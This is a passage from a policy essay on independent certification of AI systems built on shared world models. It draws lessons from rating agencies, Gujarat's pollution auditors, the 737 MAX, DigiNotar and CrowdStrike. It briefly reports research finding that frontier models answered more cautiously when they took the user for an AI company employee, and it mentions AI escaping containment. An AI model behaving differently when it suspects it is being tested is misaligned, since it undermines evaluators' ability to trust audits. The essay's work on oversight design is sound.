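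Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings got worse. They rose by an average of well under one notch (a single step, such as from A to A+). They also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, which suggests that they were less informative, and worse at predicting which companies would default. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that competition reduces the future profits an agency would lose by damaging its reputation.

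The finding is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for lasting, unrecorded differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This weakens the claim that Fitch's arrival inflated ratings but doesn't support the claim that it raised standards.

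Entry raised standards in two markets where the entrant had aims other than pleasing issuers. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) studied S&P's entry into insurer ratings, a market A.M. Best had long dominated. S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar grade, and the stronger insurers sought its rating to set themselves apart. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to cover it.

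Competition among certifiers can lower standards when customers can't tell good certificates from bad ones or don't care about the difference. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined millions of vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Testing stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and drivers whose cars failed were less likely to return to the same station. Drivers want to pass while their neighbours breathe the exhaust, much as an AI developer would want its certificate while other people bear the risk.

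### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

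- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper inspection.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the factories soon afterwards and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones.

The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers sent engineers to check them too. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as poor measurement.

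Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories ordinarily differ), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

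The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also dealt with misreporting, which is an easier problem than a blind spot. Gujarat's auditors could measure the truth, but many chose not to report it, and a second engineer could catch them within days. Better incentives might make a world-model provider look harder for hazards, but they can't make it report one it has never considered, such as a continent-wide heatwave.

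### The market for AI auditors

The market now forming around frontier AI resembles Gujarat's old one. Six companies have signed a White House accord on AI safety. Each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027, but those standards apply to the companies' internal controls (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), not to the auditors.

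Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the accord does omit these definitions.

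In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813, which had failed earlier, and a bill that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). SB 813 sets standards for the independent verification organisations that employ the evaluators. A newer bill, the Assure Act, would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

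Evaluators already feel the pressure that the rating agencies felt. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the new laws, told Lost Coast Outpost that evaluators talk about being careful because they want AI companies to "let us back in". Having few clients makes this pressure worse. An evaluator that depends on the six signatories loses a sixth of its clients if it drives one away, while a certifier with 100 customers loses only 1%.

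Placing auditors inside companies, as Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei has proposed, improves their access but may make them less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a desk and a badge start to see the staff as friends. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few people have that expertise, so a rule that only required more audits could lead to weak ones. David Duvenaud, who used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, also wants protection from retaliation, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*.

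Bengio has called for mandatory audits in which companies don't pick the auditor. Taking that choice away from companies was also the main change Gujarat made. If Scientist AI became a commercial source of certificates, the same rule would apply to the organisation he founded.

### Assigning providers and paying them centrally

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, since a provider gets the same number of customers however strict it is. Suppose one lax provider passes 20% of unsafe systems, while two careful ones each pass 1%. If developers choose their provider and know which one is lax, about 20% of unsafe systems pass. If the regulator assigns one provider at random, the figure falls to about 7%. Assigning two at random and requiring both to approve lowers it to about 0.14%, if their errors are independent.

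Each system has to keep the provider it is first assigned. If a developer can withdraw and reapply until it draws the lax provider, the figure returns to about 20%. The regulator would also need to recognise a refused system that is resubmitted under a new name with small changes, which is harder with software than with a factory.

A world model is easier to send to a developer than an inspector is, so assigning providers to developers would cost little. But a developer that doesn't know which provider it will be assigned has to describe its system in terms every provider can use, which is another reason to want a common modelling language.

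Assignment alone does not encourage accuracy. A provider that gets a third of the market whatever it does has little reason to spend money on finding new hazards. The regulator could fix this by basing each provider's share on measured quality, so that the best of three providers gets half the work and the worst gets a fifth. The providers would then still compete, but for work from the regulator.

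Under central payment, developers pay a levy into a pool, and the pool pays the provider the same fee whether it passes or refuses a system, so the provider's income doesn't depend on its verdict. This would also make cross-checking easier to finance. The regulator could set the levy at $12 million per system, the cost of two providers in the earlier example, and no developer could save money by skipping the second one. But a fixed fee tempts providers to do as little as possible, which is why Gujarat's reform needed spot-checks.

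For world models, a spot-check could catch catering, where a provider bends its model for a particular customer. The regulator could require each provider to deposit its model before it knows which systems it will judge, then rerun a sample of certifications on the deposited copy. It could also submit systems it knows to be unsafe under the name of an ordinary developer. The disguise matters because a provider's learned model, or its staff, might judge an obvious test more carefully. Krywko describes a similar effect in work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company's employee.

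Whoever runs the pool has a lot of power over the providers. A government that wants its national AI industry to grow could withhold work from a strict provider as effectively as an angry customer could. A government may also invest in a provider, as Canada and Germany now do in LawZero's research, and would then want it to succeed. It would be safer for an agency with a fixed budget and no stake in any provider to assign the work.

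### Scoring predictions against what happens

The obvious way to reward accuracy is to compare a provider's predictions with later events. Under a proper scoring rule, a provider gets its highest expected score by reporting what it believes. One common rule gives the provider the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened.

This works well for frequent events. If a provider certifies 1,000 systems and says each has a 1% chance of a minor incident in a year, the regulator should see about 10 incidents. If it sees 25, the provider's estimate is almost certainly too low, because 25 or more would happen by luck only about once in 20,000 years.

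Checking a provider's risk claims against accident records works badly for serious harm. Suppose the provider claims that each of 1,000 systems has a one in ten thousand chance of a serious accident each year, and the true chance is ten times higher. The regulator should then expect one serious accident a year, but there is still a 37% chance that it sees none in a given year. If it does see one, that could easily be bad luck, since there would be an accident in almost 10% of years even if the provider's claim were exactly right.

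The problem is worse for a hazard that strikes every system at once. Suppose the true chance of a continent-wide heatwave is 1% a year, and a careful provider estimates 1% while a careless one estimates 0.01%. The careless provider scores about 0.01 points better in each year without a heatwave. When a heatwave comes, it loses about 4.6 points to its rival, which wipes out the lead from more than 460 quiet years. The scoring rule therefore favours the careful provider in the long run, but there is a 90% chance that no heatwave comes in the first ten years, and the careless provider would lead throughout that time. If the regulator assigns work by score, it will move customers to the careless provider.

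Penalties don't solve this either. A provider can't lose more than it owns, so the risk of damage beyond that amount doesn't deter it. The people who trimmed the model may also have retired by the time the heatwave arrives.

It makes more sense to score the steps that lead to a catastrophe. The heatwave disaster requires neighbouring countries to run short of spare electricity on the same day, and grid operators record spare capacity every hour. If a provider consistently underestimates how often two neighbours run short together, the error would be visible within a few years, long before all the neighbours run short at once. The regulator could also count near misses, which happen more often than accidents, but companies would have to report them. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes an open letter from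 more than 400 scientists that asks for something similar. They want an international body to record every security incident in which an AI system gets out of its containment, and eventually publish it.

Even good scores on these steps would not prove that a model handles the extremes, because the pattern may change there. For example, mortgage defaults in different regions were only loosely linked until house prices fell everywhere.

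### A public floor

Since scoring is weakest where the harm is greatest, some requirements shouldn't depend on it. A public floor is a set of minimum requirements that a public body writes and every provider must meet. It could include a list of hazards that each world model must contain, a minimum probability for each hazard, and tests that every system must pass whatever the provider says, such as the week without electricity imports. Competition could still make providers cheaper or faster, but no provider could win customers by leaving heatwaves out of its world model.

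*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they can't choose a more lenient regulator. Brokers also fund it, and an AI version that the largest developers funded and helped to run would need safeguards against their influence. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that President Macron said participants in talks in Paris backed independent public assessments of advanced models.

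A minimum standard also has drawbacks. It draws on the same few experts that providers and auditors need. Developers would design their systems to only just meet it, as Gujarat's factories appeared to do on paper. Every provider would also share the standard's omissions, which would bring back a small monoculture. That is less dangerous if the standard only adds requirements and meeting it never excuses a provider from looking further.

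Providers could also help raise it. If the regulator paid them for confirmed gaps, as suggested earlier, it could add each gap to the public list. The first provider to think of a continent-wide heatwave would then protect all the other providers' customers too.

Getting such rules adopted may be the hardest part. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken that would have let a board, instead of the issuer, choose the agency to rate each new structured security. In the final law, Congress replaced the amendment with an order for the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but issuers still choose who rates their securities.

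## Can a faulty shared model be caught and its certificates withdrawn in time?

Tests before deployment will not find every gap in a world model, so a regulator also has to find gaps while certified systems are in use and withdraw the affected certificates. Gaps can be found sooner when many systems share one model, because more systems are exposed to each gap. Suppose a gap causes one failure in every 1,000 days that a certified system runs. If 100 systems rely on the model, the first failure occurs after about 10 days on average. If five providers certify 20 systems each and only one of their models has the gap, it takes about 50 days. The chance that the gap has caused no failure after a month is 5% with the shared model and 55% with the separate models.

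People discover a gap in the shared model sooner than one in the smaller provider's model, but the shared model's gap can still cause more failures. With either model, people learn of the gap from one failure. If the regulator then needs another 30 days to stop the affected systems, the shared model causes three more failures on average and the smaller provider's model causes 0.6.

Sharing one model helps more if all five separate models have gaps. If each has a different gap, it takes five failures to find them all. If they all have the same gap, 100 systems are running with it, and the first failure comes after about 10 days, just as with a shared model. Every provider can then fix the gap, as long as the regulator tells them about the failure. Much of the speed gained by sharing a model therefore comes from pooling incident reports, which a regulator can require without making everyone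 use the same model.

### When the first failure comes too late

Someone has to report a failure and recognise that it points to a fault in the world model. If companies report only one failure in five, it takes about 50 days and five failures to discover the gap in the shared model. A single failure may also look like bad luck. If investigators suspect the world model only after three failures, and every failure is reported, that takes 30 days with the shared model and 150 with the smaller provider's.

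People also have to survive the failure and have time to act on it. A regulator can treat a delivery robot knocking someone over as a warning about all the other robots, but it has no such chance when a system causes irreversible harm on a national scale.

The argument fails completely when all the systems face the hazard at the same time. Deploying more grid controllers doesn't make a continent-wide heatwave come sooner, and when one comes, the first and hundredth failures happen in the same week.

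### Stopping everything or running uncertified

If every system relies on one model, a regulator that finds a fault in it and revokes its certificates has to either stop every system or let them all run uncertified.

Suppose each failure costs $20 million. At one failure per 1,000 system-days, leaving a faulty system running costs an average of $20,000 a day. If a single system stops and others cover for it, the stoppage might cost $5,000 a day, so the regulator should stop it. But if all 100 stop together, none can cover for the others, and each stoppage might cost $100,000 a day. The regulator would then do less harm by leaving all 100 running, even though it knows their certificates are false. Developers and the provider can work this out, which weakens the threat of withdrawal.

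With five providers, the regulator could stop the 20 systems that rely on the faulty model while the other 80 took over their work. With one provider, the regulator's best option is often to narrow the certificates, for example by letting grid controllers keep running only if they hold enough reserve power to manage without imports. This works only if the regulator already understands the gap in the model well enough to know which restriction would make the systems safe.

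### Four failures of something shared

No one has had to withdraw a world model, but people have had to withdraw other things that many systems shared. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity, after an intruder broke into it. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In December 2026, two AI companies announced weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

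| Case | What the systems shared | Time to detection | Time to repair | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2017–2020 | An assumption about how pilots would react | 19 months from certification to the first crash, then 4½ months to the grounding | 20 months | Other aircraft types |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Browsers' trust in the company | 9 days inside the company, 7 weeks for everyone else | Days for browsers, weeks for Dutch public services | Other issuers |
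| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One update file | Minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 10 days to restore 99% of machines | Manual work and unaffected computers |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Mathematical weaknesses in algorithms now in use | Unknown, because the companies withheld the discovery dates | Under way, with a target of mid-2027 at the two companies | Standards published in 2024 |

### The pilots Boeing assumed

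The 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to a faulty world model, because the error was in an assumption behind the certificate. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing rated this hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem immediately.

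The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft models, and that these were consistent with official guidance. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it triggered the nose-down movement directly and did not simulate the failed sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The test therefore left out the confusion that made the assumptions wrong. The board's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what crews experienced.

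On the flight before the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but the NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the repeated nose-down movements. The aircraft crashed on its next flight, killing all 189 people on board.

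Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure (FAA, 2020). The order narrowed the aircraft's certificate in the way described above, but safety still depended on pilots reacting correctly. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Chinese and European regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash, once it had data linking the two accidents. In the earlier example, a 135-day delay would add 13.5 failures if 100 systems shared the model and 2.7 if 20 did.

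Repairing the 737 MAX took much longer than the software change alone would suggest. More than 40 FAA staff worked on it full time, for a total of over 60,000 hours. They found another rare failure, in the flight control computers, that also required pilots to react in time. An aviation authority outside the United States also started with MCAS but quickly widened its review to the whole flight control system, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*. A world-model provider would probably face a similar delay. It might add continent-wide heatwaves to its model and rerun 100 verifications within days, but the regulator would want to know what else the model had left out.

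Regulators grounded one type of aircraft, but not the others that Boeing had certified with the same assumptions. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers recheck those assumptions for every other US-certified airliner, and that it alert regulators abroad, who often follow similar guidance. Keeping the other aircraft in service was probably sensible given their long safety records, but it also shows how hard it is to withdraw an assumption that a whole industry relies on.

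In August 2017 Boeing learned of a related fault. A warning meant to show when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. Boeing's reason was that the warning wasn't necessary for safety. A provider that found a small gap in its world model could easily reason the same way and leave the correction for the next release.

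### DigiNotar and CrowdStrike

DigiNotar also kept quiet about its failure, and its certificates were harder to withdraw. An intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates in July 2011, including one that somebody could use to pose as Google and read the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and told neither the browser makers nor the public. The fraud came to light on 28 August, when a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome rejected the certificate, which every other check accepted, because it carried its own list of Google's genuine keys and so did not depend on the shared source of trust.

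Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days. Removal was harder in the Netherlands, where the tax office and other public services used its certificates. The Dutch government at first vouched for the part of DigiNotar that served the state, then stopped trusting the whole company on 3 September. Microsoft delayed its update for Dutch users by about a week so that public services could replace their certificates, which meant those users had to keep relying on DigiNotar in the meantime.

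Other issuers provided the fallback, but having many issuers also contributed to the problem. Browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any trusted issuer, so the weakest issuer put all websites at risk. Similarly, if any one provider's approval is enough to deploy an AI system, adding providers makes a replacement easier to find but gives unsafe systems more chances to be approved.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out an update to its security software that crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers but including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike noticed the error easily and withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the machines that had already crashed couldn't start properly. Most could not receive the correction over the internet, and staff had to repair many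 of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike had checked the update before release, but the checking program wrongly expected the security software to supply 21 pieces of data for each check, when it supplied only 20. The update file contained the same mistake, so it passed. Customers could protect themselves from faulty new releases of the main software by running an older version, but CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all of them at once because it wanted to respond quickly to new threats.

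### A fallback that already existed

The December 2026 case has gone better so far. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that each had found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and were there from the start, so even a bug-free implementation could be exposed. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, but they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery is new and valid and saw no immediate threat.

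In this case, people found the fault by looking for it, without waiting for an accident. A regulator could do the same with a shared world model by paying several teams to use the strongest AI available to search for hazards it leaves out. Attackers with similar AI could run the same search, so the provider would need to correct the model quickly.

Users of the weak algorithms can switch to an alternative because NIST, the US standards agency, had already published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in 2024. NIST began that work in 2016 because of a different danger, that large quantum computers would break existing encryption. About 70% of UK internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Martin. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

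Even with a replacement ready, the switch to quantum-resistant encryption will take years in some places. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in 2026. The National Security Agency is now telling operators of sensitive networks to list the algorithms they use and deal with equipment that can't be updated. A security executive told Otto that the switch would be hardest for critical infrastructure operators with little money or staff. Some AI systems would be similarly slow to fix if their world model failed, since a small hospital can't redesign its drug-dispensing robots as fast as a large technology company can change its servers.

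### Catching the fault earlier

Staged updates limit how many systems a bad release can reach. A provider could release a new version of its world model to five systems, wait, and then extend it to the rest. This would catch an error like CrowdStrike's within minutes, but it is much less effective against rare hazards. If a fault causes one failure per 1,000 system-days, five systems running for 30 days have only a 14% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 system-days, or 600 days with five systems. Staging also delays corrections. If the new version adds a missing hazard, the other 95 systems keep running the old version while the provider waits. Providers will therefore want an exception for urgent updates, and CrowdStrike's faulty file went out through that kind of exception.

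Run-time checks of the world model's assumptions can warn of a problem before anything fails. The repaired 737 MAX has a simple check of this kind, a monitor that detects and stops erroneous trim commands from the flight control computers without waiting for the pilots. For more complex systems, Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and a backup controller together, so that the guarantee also covers the handover to the backup.

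The obvious drawback of monitors is false alarms. If 100 grid controllers each had a one in ten thousand chance per hour of a false alarm, there would be about 88 a year, and each one might switch a region to power rationing unnecessarily. A looser threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more real problems. When the controllers share a model, their monitors may also all detect the same broken assumption and switch 100 controllers to their backups in the same hour, so somebody has to check that the grid can handle it.

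The alarms are more useful if companies have to send them to the regulator. If 30 controllers in different countries raise alarms because imports are scarcer than in the shared model, the regulator has evidence of a fault in the model before any controller fails. Mandatory reporting restores some of the speed that made sharing attractive, and it works with one provider or several. However, it requires companies to disclose operating data that they would rather keep private.

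### Making certificates easier to replace

The easiest measure is to record which version of which world model each certificate rests on. Without that record, a regulator that learns of a gap must first find out who is affected, as network operators are now doing with their algorithms. Ammann's programme plans a versioned store that records how each model, specification and proof was developed. It would also check changes incrementally, so adding a fact to a model wouldn't require rechecking everything.

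If the record also listed the parts of the model each proof used, the regulator could recheck only the certificates that relied on the faulty part. Suppose 30 of 100 certificates used the model's electricity component. At the earlier price of $1 million per certification, rechecking only those would cost $30 million instead of $100 million. But a limited recheck could miss affected systems, because the record wouldn't include hazards that the model leaves out. For example, if heatwaves also close roads and the model omits this, the regulator wouldn't see from the record that the delivery robots need rechecking too.

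The record of AI certificates should be open enough for outsiders to spot mistakes. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers moved towards public logs of website certificates, and Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018. Website owners can now search the logs for certificates they never requested. A public record of AI certificates would carry a risk that website logs mostly avoid, because an attacker who found one gap in the shared model could use the record as a list of vulnerable systems. The regulator might therefore publish the certificates but keep the details of each proof confidential.

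Expiry dates help with the hardest part of withdrawal, which is avoiding a shutdown of every system on the same day. If 100 certificates each last a year and the renewal dates are spread evenly, about two expire every week. A regulator that loses confidence in a model can stop renewing certificates based on it and move systems to another model a few at a time. Website certificates are also getting shorter lives, with the maximum falling in stages from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Renewing every AI certificate once a year would cost $100 million, and once a quarter $400 million. Renewal achieves nothing if the provider reruns the same proof on the same model, so each renewal should use the latest version of the model and the incident reports since the previous renewal.

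All of this works better if the regulator has a second model to move systems to. At the earlier prices, a second model costs $500 million to build. The standby also has to stay in use, because staff leave and data go out of date. Certifying a tenth of the systems on both models each year would cost another $10 million and would show whether the standby still works. Requiring every system to pass both models before deployment would give more protection than a standby alone. If the standby can handle five certifications a week, moving 100 systems takes 20 weeks, so the regulator should decide in advance which systems to move first.

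The standby model may have the same fault. If separately built models share between a third and a half of their errors, there is roughly that chance that the replacement omits the same hazard. Cryptographers now have a similar worry about their own fallback. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI state that the attack is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack does not break the standards, because using it against them would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks.

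CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) still recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography. It also recommends systems that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and more standards based on diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the switch.

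For world models, the same advice would favour a standby that differs from the main model, even if it is less precise. If the regulator switched to a cautious hand-written model, 30 of the 100 systems might fail certification. Stopping them would be expensive, but the other 70 could cover for some of them.
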